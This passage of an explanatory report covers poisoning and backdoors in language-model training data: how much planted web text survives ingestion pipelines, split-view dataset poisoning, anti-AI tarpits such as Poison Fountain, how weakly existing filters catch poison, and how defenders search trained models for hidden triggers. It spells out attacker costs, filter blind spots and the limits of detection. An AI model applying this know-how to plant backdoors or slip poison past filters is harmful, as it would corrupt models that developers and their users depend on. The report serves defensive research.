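A rare trigger does not guarantee survival either. Zhang and colleagues' models almost always wrote gibberish when given a fixed string, but the agents rarely produced the command after one. Triggers in ordinary wording gave the strongest result of all with the file paths and one of the weakest with the brands.

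The content of post-training probably matters more. Clean tuning examples, like clean pretraining text, never contain the gibberish trigger, so they don't directly counteract it. Safety training does counteract planted compliance with harmful requests, because it repeatedly teaches the model to refuse them. The agents' post-training gave them practice in the skill that the planted command required. The effect of post-training on the brand preference is less clear. Few tuning examples are likely to compare Citroen with Renault, but chat training may teach a model to make more balanced comparisons in general.

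The form of the poison is another likely cause, and the agent experiments provide the best evidence for it. The half-million prose documents covered thousands of topics in 50 styles, while the sample conversations came in only 20, so variety may account for some of the gap between 92.7% and 3.2%. Graf and colleagues used just 40 short texts for each pair of brands. At 0.1% of 52 billion tokens, their largest model must have been trained on each text around 20,000 times. It may have learned those sentences well without forming a preference general enough to carry over to a new format.

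Many developers now add a phase between pretraining and post-training in which the model sees more high-quality data. None of these experiments included this phase, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* lists its effect on planted behaviours as an open question.

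## Estimating how much planted web text reaches a training set

All the training experiments described so far began with the poison already in the data, but an outsider first has to get it there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a very large literature had taken this step for granted, and they measured it for image datasets and Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues (2026) followed comments planted on ordinary web pages through each stage of an ingestion pipeline.

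### Pictures that change after a dataset lists them

When an image dataset is only a list of web addresses and captions, an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and replace the images before developers download them. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's publisher and the developer see different content at the same address.

In 2022 the researchers looked up every domain in ten such datasets. Expired domains had hosted 0.71% of the 408 million pictures in LAION-400M and 1.51% of the 747 million in COYO-700M. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either dataset for about $60 a year, which is about 41,000 pictures in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release. Collecting it took nearly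 a year, and some of the earliest domains had already expired by then.

The attacker can't change the captions, so they can only choose subjects that appear in the captions of pictures hosted on cheap expired domains. This limit was weak in practice. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it to match pictures with text. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. A similar attack, meant to make a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe, worked more than 90% of the time.

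To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought several expired domains from each, logged the requests, and returned an error instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They found no sign that anyone had done so. In one dataset of 3.3 million pictures, for which they had the originals, only one domain had both a new owner and clearly different content. It belonged to a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. The search covered only domains with more than ten pictures, so it could have missed a small attack.

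### Checking each picture against its fingerprint

Checking each picture's cryptographic hash prevents the switch. The publishers of six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool.

The check also discards pictures with harmless changes, because these alter the hash too. Of 3.3 million pictures from a 2018 download, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the pictures still available, although most of the websites had probably just resized or recompressed them. A perceptual hash would keep more of the pictures because it tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match it.

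A matching hash proves only that the developer has the same picture as the publisher. A picture that was already poisoned when the publisher compiled the list still gets a valid hash, so a Nightshade picture on an artist's own website would pass.

Wikipedia regularly releases snapshots of all its articles, and many text datasets include them. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was captured. Without making any edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia could have entered a snapshot if the attacker had timed them well. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. Bans and limits on how fast one user can edit would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

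They propose holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and nobody reviews the changes to billions of pages.

### The HALFLIFE formula

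For ordinary web pages, then, a developer needs to know how much planted text the existing stages let through. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate this for text that an outsider adds to somebody else's page:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the probability that a page accepts text from outsiders. P(captured) is the probability that text added to such a page remains after crawling and text extraction. P(not filtered) is the probability that the captured text passes the filters. Each probability is conditional on the step before, so the formula doesn't assume the steps are independent. For example, if pages with comments tend to be worse written than other pages, P(not filtered) already reflects that.

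The researchers applied the method to public comments, with pages from Common Crawl and the filters used to build Dolma 3. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. They then inserted simulated comments and recorded how many survived each stage.

| Step | Share that passes | Left from 1,000,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
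| It passes the first filter | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| It passes the second filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| It passes the third filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The final figure of 1,340 in a million is about 0.13%. Text extraction left most of the comments in place, but the filters together passed only 5.5% of what reached them.

The 0.13% is an average over all web pages, most of which have no comments. An attacker would ignore those pages. Once a comment is on a page, its survival rate is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 3.9%. This figure is more useful to a developer who wants to know what the pipeline does to planted text.

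An attacker would have to cover about 187,000 randomly chosen pages to get an average of 250 surviving documents, the number that was enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. Only about 6,300 of those pages would carry comments, so the attacker would need to place about that many comments. This is a modest number for a spam campaign, even though the pipeline removes 96% of planted comments.

The comparison with 250 documents probably overstates the danger, though. The poison documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and a comment is usually much shorter. In the brand-preference experiments, the lowest poison rate that Graf and colleagues tested was 0.001% of tokens, or 520,000 tokens for their largest model. At 50 tokens per comment, reaching that amount would take 10,400 surviving comments, or about 264,000 placed ones. Most of the resulting preference disappeared in later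 training anyway.

### Why the comments were simulated

Graf and colleagues altered saved copies of web pages and ran them through the pipeline, rather than posting thousands of false comments on real websites. Those comments could have harmed readers and site owners. Common Crawl might also have archived them, and other developers might then have trained on them.

This does not show whether a real comment would appear in the page in the same form. To check, the researchers installed WordPress, a program for running websites, on their own machine with default settings and posted a comment. The comment appeared in both the page's HTML and the extracted text. WordPress is a sensible choice for this test because it was on 85% of the 372,883 pages with comment software in a larger sample.

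The filters might also have removed simulated comments at a different rate from ones people write. Of the natural comments already on the pages, 7.2% passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of the simulated ones. If planted comments passed at the same rate as natural ones, the overall estimate would rise from 0.13% to about 0.18%, which makes little practical difference.

The rates are similar because the filters evaluate whole documents. In a hypothetical page with a 950-word article and a 50-word comment, the comment is 5% of the text, so whether it gets through depends mostly on the quality of the article, not on whether the comment is sensible or false. This supports the simulation, but it also means these filters hardly distinguish planted comments from genuine ones.

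### Advertisements and other text that crawlers never see

Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the Common Crawl pages they examined, although advertising looks like an even easier route because anyone can pay an advertising network to show a message on thousands of websites. Of more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and 0.15% contained banner images. The researchers couldn't classify the rest.

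The advertising slots were empty because Common Crawl saves a page's HTML without running its scripts. When someone opens the page, a script starts an auction among advertisers, and the winner's advertisement then fills the slot.

Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them contained an embedded page whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, none of it from advertisers. About two thirds of that text was suggested search topics from Google, and the rest was stray program code.

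The result applies only to advertisements that networks place automatically. Graf and colleagues excluded sponsored articles and advertisements that the site's owner places directly, which may be ordinary text in the page. A developer can't conclude from this experiment that paid content in general stays out of the training data.

A real propaganda network ran into the same obstacle. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, an Atlantic Council research group that studies influence operations, describes a search of Common Crawl for pages from several state-linked networks. One of them, Glassbridge, is a group of public-relations firms that distributes Chinese state media under other names. Its websites load their articles with scripts, and the saved copies DFRLab checked contained no article text. But press releases on the same domains were in plain HTML, and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open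 base model from Meta, completed one almost word for word when given its opening.

DFRLab also examined the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Operators who publish on their own domains control what appears there, so P(injectable) is 100% and the outcome depends on the later steps. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site grew much faster than that, so the crawler was still missing many of its pages.

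A page in the archive may not reach a training set. Common Crawl saved nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation during 2023, but DFRLab couldn't get the Llama model to reproduce any of its articles. Meta's filters may have removed them. Or the model may have trained on them without memorising the exact wording, because models memorise repeated text more readily. The model did reproduce an article from the Russian broadcaster RT that had at least 17 saved copies.

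### What rewriting removes

Graf and colleagues tested how rephrasing by a language model affects poison. They planted four kinds, one for each behaviour that Zhang and colleagues had tested in their models, in at least 257 documents each. The documents had already passed the quality filters. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What the researchers looked for | Survival rate |
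|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Repetition of earlier text after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| An answer to a harmful request after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

The differences arise because a model that paraphrases a paragraph keeps its meaning and changes its wording. The model usually drops a rare string or a run of random characters because it has no meaning to keep. It rewords a claim such as "Citroen makes more comfortable cars than Renault".

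In the harmful-request test, rewriting usually removed the trigger but left the harmful answer in the training set. This prevents the model from learning to answer only when the trigger is present. Any effect of the remaining answer should appear without a trigger, where ordinary safety tests are more likely to catch it.

Because these documents had already passed the filters, we can multiply these rates by the earlier ones. Of 10,000 planted comments, about 394 would get through extraction and filtering. After rewriting, about 257 would remain if the comments contained a claim about a brand, but only about five if they contained gibberish and a trigger. Training only on rewritten text therefore protects a developer well against the kind of poison used in the 250-document experiment, but poorly against plain false statements.

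This test used one rewriting model with one prompt, and a different prompt could preserve more of the original wording. Rewriting also offers no protection if the developer trains on the original documents as well as the rewritten ones.

### Three changes to the pipeline

Graf and colleagues proposed three defences, each adding information that the existing filters ignore. They didn't measure how well any of the defences works.

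Comment-aware extraction separates what visitors wrote from what the site published. The pipeline can then delete the comments or filter them more strictly. The extractor that the researchers used, Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, already has a setting for whether comment sections count as main content. A team can therefore test this defence with little work, provided the software recognises the comment sections on most sites.

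If better extraction removed nine tenths of the comments that now get through, P(captured) would fall from 71.9% to about 7%, and about 39 of 10,000 planted comments would survive instead of 394. It would also remove useful discussion. On a forum or a question-and-answer site, the text that visitors write is often the best reason to collect the page. Filtering comments separately would keep some of this text, but a quality classifier has little to judge in a few sentences and may give a fluent false claim a high score.

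Provenance-aware filtering selects text by its source. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers flag pages where anyone can post without logging in, or include them less often in training. In their larger sample, 84,429 of the 372,883 pages with comment software, or 23%, had such open forms. A rule this broad would also penalise many honest blogs, since an open form doesn't show that anyone has misused it. The rule would do nothing about sites that the attacker owns.

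The pipeline can also compare successive crawls of the same page and flag pages where new visitor text has appeared. An earlier crawl shows what has changed, though it isn't a trusted reference like a picture's hash. Any lively discussion will change between crawls, so this check alone would produce many false alarms. Looking for similar new passages on many unrelated pages would be more informative, because a campaign of thousands of comments would probably produce them. The comparison would miss poison that was already in the earliest available copy.

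Website owners can also help by requiring an account, limiting how often a visitor can post, and removing repetitive comments. Most of the affected pages run on WordPress, so a change to its default settings could reach many sites at once. Model developers don't control these measures, so they have to plan for unprotected pages.

### How far the estimate applies

With 181,857 pages, the statistical error on the 3.4% is only about a tenth of a percentage point, or somewhat more if many pages came from the same sites. The larger uncertainty is whether other pipelines and real websites behave the same way.

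The filtering figures come from one open pipeline, and even a change of text extractor can greatly affect which pages survive. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same Common Crawl pages through three extractors and then applied the same filtering procedure. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. Trafilatura is designed to keep lists, tables and comments, while jusText is designed to keep mainly full sentences, so the share of planted comments that survives extraction probably varies between extractors too.

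Li and colleagues recommend combining the output of several extractors, which increased usable text by up to 71% without hurting performance on standard tests. This gives every page, including those with planted text, several chances to pass the filters. A team that adopts the method should measure the survival rate again instead of relying on a figure from a single extractor.

Different filters also keep different amounts of ordinary text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that the pipeline behind FineWeb kept 33.2% of raw Common Crawl pages that passed language identification, while the pipeline behind C4, another public corpus, kept 46.8%. These rates are for whole pages, so they can't replace the filtering figures in HALFLIFE.

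Graf and colleagues also used Common Crawl as a stand-in for the private crawlers of large AI companies. Those crawlers may visit other sites, return more often, or run scripts and so collect comments that Common Crawl misses. The companies publish too little about their crawlers for outsiders to tell whether planted text survives at a higher or lower rate in the data they collect.

Other gaps make the estimate too high. A saved page can show a comment form without showing the protections behind it, such as server software that blocks automated posts. Moderators may delete a comment before the next crawl, and the crawler may not return to that page. The simulation skips these steps because it places the text in a page that Common Crawl has already saved. If only half of real comments reached a saved page, every later figure would halve, and about 197 of 10,000 attempts would remain.

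An attacker who chooses pages carefully may do better than average, since filters accept some sites far more often than others. The risk may also be greater for languages with little web text, where the same number of planted documents makes up a larger share of the total. HALFLIFE doesn't measure this language risk because the pipeline keeps only pages that its language filter rates as English.

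## How existing filters treated poison already on the web

HALFLIFE, the estimate of how much planted web text gets through a pipeline, relied on simulated comments. Several public tools already send bad text to real crawlers. Reddit users discussing these tools asserted in 11 threads that the text gets past training-data filters, and in 16 threads they expected the filters to remove it. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, written mostly by researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, tests both predictions. It takes the output of three tools, looks for such output in a public web archive, and runs it through four public pipelines.

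### What the three tools do

Poison Fountain is a web service that returns deliberately wrong text and code. Participating website owners set up their servers to recognise crawlers and forward their requests to the service. Each request produces a new document, usually code or text that reads like technical documentation.

Its operators want to damage AI models. In a statement on the project's website, which Futurism quoted in January 2026, they agreed with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species and wrote, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told The Register that the members work for major US AI companies. Much of the visible work comes from one developer, who wrote over half of the posts in the project's Reddit forum and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June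 2026.

Nepenthes is a tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Each page loads slowly and links only to more such pages. A Markov chain generates the text by picking each word at random from those that followed the preceding words in a sample text, so short phrases may look normal but the page as a whole makes no sense. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, the program's pseudonymous creator, Aaron B, described two uses. A site owner can surround real pages with so many false ones that a crawler is unlikely to find the real ones, or can try to waste an AI company's computing power.

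Gergely Nagy wrote Iocaine after seeing Nepenthes, when AI crawlers were using nearly all of his server's bandwidth, he told Ars Technica (*AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*). The documentation for Iocaine 1.0.0 describes a tool that gives crawlers generated garbage and everyone else the normal site. By version 3.5.1, the documentation put more weight on reducing the load from crawlers without inconveniencing human visitors.

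A tarpit can trap a crawler even if none of its pages reach a training set. The CISPA team ran a crawler on a private copy of Iocaine and stopped it after 1,500 requests, when it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit. On a control site with pages of similar size and the same number of links per page, the crawler ran out of addresses after 395 requests. Poison Fountain, however, can affect a model only if its documents get through the pipeline.

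### Errors in the Poison Fountain documents

The team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. Three researchers then audited a random sample of 322, about half of them code, and settled each label by majority vote. They looked for false factual claims, broken logic, calls to functions that don't exist, and misuse of real ones.

They found at least one defect in 219 documents, or 68.0%. The rate was 66.5% for code and 69.6% for text. Over half of the code documents misused a real function, and 41.8% of the text documents stated an invented fact. One document was a fluent report of a baseball game involving a team that doesn't exist. Another was a valid program with two branches swapped, so it failed to save a value whenever there was one.

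The auditors found nothing wrong with the remaining third. The service therefore serves usable material along with the errors, which makes its output harder to tell from ordinary documents.

### What the crawler stored

The team searched Common Crawl because AI companies' crawls are private. They started from 173 candidate addresses, mostly from Reddit, and kept the eight where someone had publicly disclosed that a tool was serving generated pages. They downloaded every archived page from those eight addresses and checked whether it contained tool output. Three of the eight had such pages in the monthly crawls from January to June 2026.

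| Source | Saved copies | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The blogger's tarpit serves the same small pool of pages at many addresses, so deduplication removes most of the copies. Deduplication would remove very little from the other two, which generate different text for each request or address.

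The total of 564 excludes the largest source, the 4,353 distinct documents that Common Crawl stored from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. The team left them out because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed those sites.

All three sources in the table belong to the tools' developers, so the count is weak evidence of how much poison arrives through ordinary websites that forward crawlers to Poison Fountain. The team checked one such site and found no record of it in Common Crawl.

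The team's only evidence that tool output reaches a finished training corpus is a single Nepenthes page in FineWeb. FineWeb's data ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so only Nepenthes pages could have been in it. The team searched the parts of FineWeb that came from two crawls, which had captured 36 Nepenthes pages. The timestamp of the page they found matches the archived copy to the second. The page includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter rated it English with 98.5% confidence.

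When the team ran archived maze pages through a reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0% survived. At that rate, about 1.1 of the 36 pages would survive, which is close to the one observed. A single page is weak confirmation, but it gives some reason to trust the reproduced pipelines in the larger tests.

### Survival in four pipelines

The team ran the text through the pipelines used to build the public corpora FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline. They added unfiltered Common Crawl pages and genuine documentation from seven open-source software projects for comparison.

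| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, generated from books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, generated from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Code went through the pipeline behind StarCoder2, a family of open code models.

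| Code | StarCoder2 pipeline |
|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 93.6% |
| Raw files from GitHub | 95.0% |
| The Stack, an existing code corpus | 95.3% |

Two of the three text pipelines kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's output than of the raw web, mostly because only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English and the pipelines discard the rest. FineWeb kept a much smaller share of Poison Fountain's output than of the raw pages that passed the language filter, while C4 kept a slightly larger share.

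DCLM-baseline kept only 1.2% of documents that were already in FineWeb, so its low figure doesn't show that its filters detect errors either.

The code result is the most worrying for a developer. Of the audited code documents, 66.5% were defective before filtering, and 65.2% of those that StarCoder2's pipeline kept were defective. The pipeline kept 93.6% of the documents, so about 610 defective ones would remain from every 1,000. However, the pipeline was designed for files from public code repositories, and Poison Fountain serves its code from web addresses, so the 93.6% applies only if somebody uploads the code to a repository.

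### Why wrong text passes and correct text fails

StarCoder2's pipeline removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, files with very long lines, and files that are mostly markup. A program with its branches reversed has none of these features. Nearly all of the Poison Fountain code (99.7%) was syntactically valid. Checking that imports refer to software that exists wouldn't have helped much, because only 3.0% of imports in Poison Fountain's code couldn't be traced, compared with 10.0% in The Stack.

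When the text pipelines discarded Poison Fountain documents, it was because of how the documents looked. One rule about the characters in a document's words accounts for 97.2% of the removals. The same rule discarded real technical documentation at an even higher rate. FineWeb's pipeline kept 0.3% of the real documentation but 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text in the same style, so a developer who relaxed the rule to recover useful manuals would also let in more poison.

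Filters based on machine learning did no better. Run alone, DCLM-baseline's quality classifier passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. It also passed 89.7% of Iocaine's output, which consists of titles, links and strings of words with no article. In the full pipeline, stages before the classifier removed all of the Iocaine pages. Another classifier, which rates educational value, scored Poison Fountain text slightly above FineWeb, perhaps because the poison reads like documentation.

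Page format also explains why one tarpit's pages passed the filters far more often than the others'. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of the blogger's pages and C4's kept 63.6%, although their text was as meaningless as that of Nepenthes. The CISPA team rebuilt the page format and filled it with different generated text, and most of those pages also passed FineWeb's pipeline. When the team then changed only the format, the share of pages that survived ranged from almost all to none, and the changes that mattered differed between pipelines. A pipeline that removes most of one tarpit's pages may therefore still let through another's, even if the text is equally meaningless.

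### Poison that is known to work

Nobody has shown that the output of these tools changes a model, so the team also tested poison samples from three published attacks that had succeeded in experiments. One used movie reviews with a rare trigger word to fool a text classifier. TrojanPuzzle planted a backdoor in code-completion models. The third, SUDO, poisoned preference-training data so that a trigger word made a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The team ran each poison sample and its clean original through the same filters.

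In every test, the survival rates of poisoned and clean documents differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. The text pipelines kept poisoned and clean reviews at identical rates. For TrojanPuzzle, the poisoned versions' survival rate was at most 3.3 points lower than the clean versions', and for SUDO the difference ranged from 5.9 points lower to 6.4 points higher. Filtering that removes poisoned and clean examples at the same rate shrinks the dataset without changing the poison's share of it.

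A perplexity filter, which discards unpredictable text, removed slightly more of the poisoned reviews because of the rare word in them. The published pipelines don't include that filter, and it would be of little use against Poison Fountain, whose text is more predictable than FineWeb's (median perplexity of 31 versus 42).

These attacks target data that often bypasses a web pipeline. Reviews used to train a classifier and answers used for preference training usually come from separate collections with their own checks. The test is good evidence that common filters are insensitive to poison, but it doesn't estimate how often such samples would enter a particular company's data.

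### Language models as auditors

If rules about form can't find errors, a developer might ask a language model to read each document and look for them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* compares six models with the human auditors on the same 322 documents, using the same definitions of a defect. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which gives the agreement between two raters after allowing for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

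pₒ is the share of documents on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their own overall rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kimi-K2, the best of the six models, agreed with the human auditors on 80% of documents. The auditors called 68.0% of the documents defective and Kimi-K2 called 59.6% defective, so they would agree by chance on 0.680 × 0.596 + 0.320 × 0.404, or about 53.5%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.80 − 0.535) ÷ (1 − 0.535), or 0.57. The other five models scored between 0.16 and 0.56. The auditors scored 0.92 among themselves, but on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for three or more raters, so their score is only roughly comparable with the models'.

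Three of the models estimated the overall defect rate about as well as the humans but flagged different documents. Such a model might help a team estimate how bad a source is, but it would be poor at choosing which documents to delete. All six models flagged fewer documents than the humans did for broken logic and misused functions, which a reader can often find only by following the whole document. They came closer to the humans' counts for invented names and facts.

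The published totals imply that Kimi-K2 missed about 46 of the 219 defective documents and wrongly flagged about 19 of the 103 sound ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 180,000 of every million sound documents. Ordinary web pages may be easier to judge than Poison Fountain's output, and none of the six models was among the strongest of late 2026. A stronger model that could also run the code and look up facts would probably do better, but it would cost much more per document.

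### From a crawl to a changed model

The CISPA team showed that tool output entered a public archive and that one page reached a public training corpus. They did not train any models on what they collected, so they did not show that any model behaves differently as a result. They tested only public pipelines, and companies may have stricter private ones.

The 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the gibberish experiment all contained the same trigger, followed by the same kind of output. Poison Fountain instead generates new errors for each request, and every defect that the auditors confirmed occurred only once in the 2,000 collected documents. Without a repeated false claim or a shared trigger, the 564 documents aren't comparable to those 250. The output is closer to availability poisoning, which more clean data should dilute. A large amount of faulty code might still make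 a model a slightly worse programmer, but nobody has tested this with Poison Fountain's output.

The same variety makes the poison hard to find afterwards. The team looked for distinctive strings that would identify Poison Fountain documents elsewhere on the web, but found that only ordinary names and licence text from the real sources behind the output recurred. They recommend that developers watch for public disclosures, since all three captured sources had appeared in Reddit posts. This takes little effort and doesn't require judging the text, but it misses sites that forward crawlers to Poison Fountain without announcing it.

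### Protest and harm to third parties

Many site owners who use tarpits complain that some crawlers ignore robots.txt, the file owners use to ask crawlers to stay away. 404 Media reports that OpenAI's crawler hit one man's network of web pages more than 3 million times in a day, and that Anthropic's hit the repair company iFixit more than a million times in a day. *Webmaster! It's time to serve slop to AI crawlers* (2026) describes similar floods of pointless requests from Meta and Anthropic. Owners of small sites pay for this traffic but don't benefit from it.

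Others defend poisoning as a protest against the use of creative work without permission. In *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, Tanner, Vered and Cadman (2026) place poisoning in a tradition of workplace sabotage that includes hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. In an extract on SoylentNews, they write that poisoning might break US or UK computer-misuse laws and would probably breach AI companies' terms of service. They add that philosophers have long accepted that civil disobedience can be justified where legal practices cause serious injustice.

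Self-defence justifies some uses better than others. A tarpit that catches only crawlers that ignored a request to stay out affects those who caused the problem. But the robots.txt file on the Nepenthes developer's site leaves the maze open to every crawler, and Poison Fountain returns generated text even when a crawler requests robots.txt. Well-behaved crawlers can therefore collect the output too, and both academic researchers and AI companies use Common Crawl's archive.

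The main objection is that any harm would fall on people outside the dispute. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* expresses sympathy for artists and authors but warns about models in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often rely on narrower datasets with fewer security checks. The Croatian newspaper 24sata argues more broadly in *'Otrovat ćemo vam modele'* that a poisoned web hurts everyone who relies on search and automatic summaries. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that such methods can manipulate models but doubts that they count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

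*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports that a group that spreads misinformation once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This shows that false text has already reached ordinary users, but it isn't evidence of a poisoned model, because a search summary can repeat a false page without any training on it.

The objection applies much more to Poison Fountain than to the tarpits. A tarpit wastes the crawler operator's time and bandwidth even when filters discard every page, and few readers would believe its text. Poison Fountain can hurt an AI company only by making its models less reliable, and a programmer who accepts a faulty suggestion is likely to be harmed before the company is.

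## Searching a trained model for an unknown trigger

Filters miss some poison, so a developer may also want to check the finished model. If they already suspect a trigger, they can easily test it by adding it to some prompts and seeing whether the answers change. Otherwise, they have to try many strings, some of which will change a clean model's answers too.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such a search works when the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests. The defender has neither the training data nor a trusted clean model, and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

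### Eight hundred poisoned models

The researchers fine-tuned six open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to produce about 800 poisoned ones. Some triggers were exact strings, such as the token "pls" or the phrase "the year is 2027". Another was a group of phrases that refer to Joe Biden, from which the researchers held back the words "Joe Biden" for testing. Other triggers were a writing style (Gen-Z slang) and, in one attack, the person under discussion.

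Poison made up 10% of the fine-tuning examples in most models, and 1% or 5% in the rest. The clean examples included requests without the trigger, paired with normal answers. The researchers also trained a control model without poison for every setup.

Not every attack worked. The table shows the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each behaviour and model size (in billions of parameters).

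| Planted behaviour | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labelling harmful requests as safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Writing in a very negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Writing negatively about one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

Some searches fail because the attack was too weak for the model to learn the backdoor. When the trigger was absent, the poisoned models usually misbehaved on less than 15% of prompts. The exceptions were the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models trained to answer harmful requests, which answered 23% and 45% of them, respectively.

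### The token look-up

In the search method that worked best, Hughes and colleagues drew about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the true trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, at the start or the end, depending on where the trigger appeared in training. They then scored every output for the behaviour of concern and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. Each search requires about 3.6 million outputs per model.

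The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Random guessing would rank it first about once in 24,000 tries. The trigger for answering harmful requests worked on 97% of prompts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. These rates are higher than the table's, perhaps because the look-up used a refusal detector, which is a looser test than the table's classifier of harmful content.

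The method failed when many other strings had the same effect as the trigger. In one 4-billion-parameter model, the trigger for answering harmful requests ranked 345th. In another of the same size, the trigger for labelling harmful requests as safe ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also flipped the label, so the ranking did little to distinguish the trigger. A defender would still have noticed a problem with that model, because a safety classifier shouldn't change its verdict whenever someone adds a word.

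The search succeeded most clearly with single tokens. With the Biden phrases, it found a category rather than a particular phrase. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter model also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", at rates of up to 97%, although neither name was a planted trigger. This makes the backdoor easier to find, but a tester who discovers it through "Barack Obama" could draw the wrong conclusion about whom the attacker targeted.

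Some triggers have no single token that a tester could insert, such as a slang style or the discussion of a particular person. Hughes and colleagues describe an attack of the second kind as invisible to anyone who searches tokens without already suspecting that person. They report the look-up's results by behaviour and type of trigger but not by poison rate. The rate probably matters, because less poison tends to produce a weaker backdoor, whose trigger is harder to distinguish from other strings.

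### A known trigger in a known position

The experiment gave the search two advantages that a real defender wouldn't have. The researchers added the true trigger to the candidates by hand, and they inserted every candidate in the position the trigger had occupied in training. The result therefore shows that the look-up can rank a trigger highly when it is already among the candidates, but it is much weaker evidence that the look-up can discover one.

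Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 has about a 19% chance of including any particular token. If the trigger is a single token, a developer can be sure to include it by trying the whole vocabulary, which takes about five times as much compute.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger within the prompt hardly changed the response of the poisoned models it examined, and that other words could also set off the behaviour. If position matters as little in other models, a tester could put every candidate at the end of the prompt and still find most triggers. But the effect of position may depend on how the attacker trained the model, so testing both the start and the end is safer.

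Longer triggers are a more serious problem. With 24,000 tokens there are 576 million ordered pairs, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would take 86.4 billion outputs. At 1,000 outputs a second, the two-token search would take 1,000 days, compared with an hour for single tokens. Searching for a phrase as long as "the year is 2027" would take longer still.

### False alarms over many candidates

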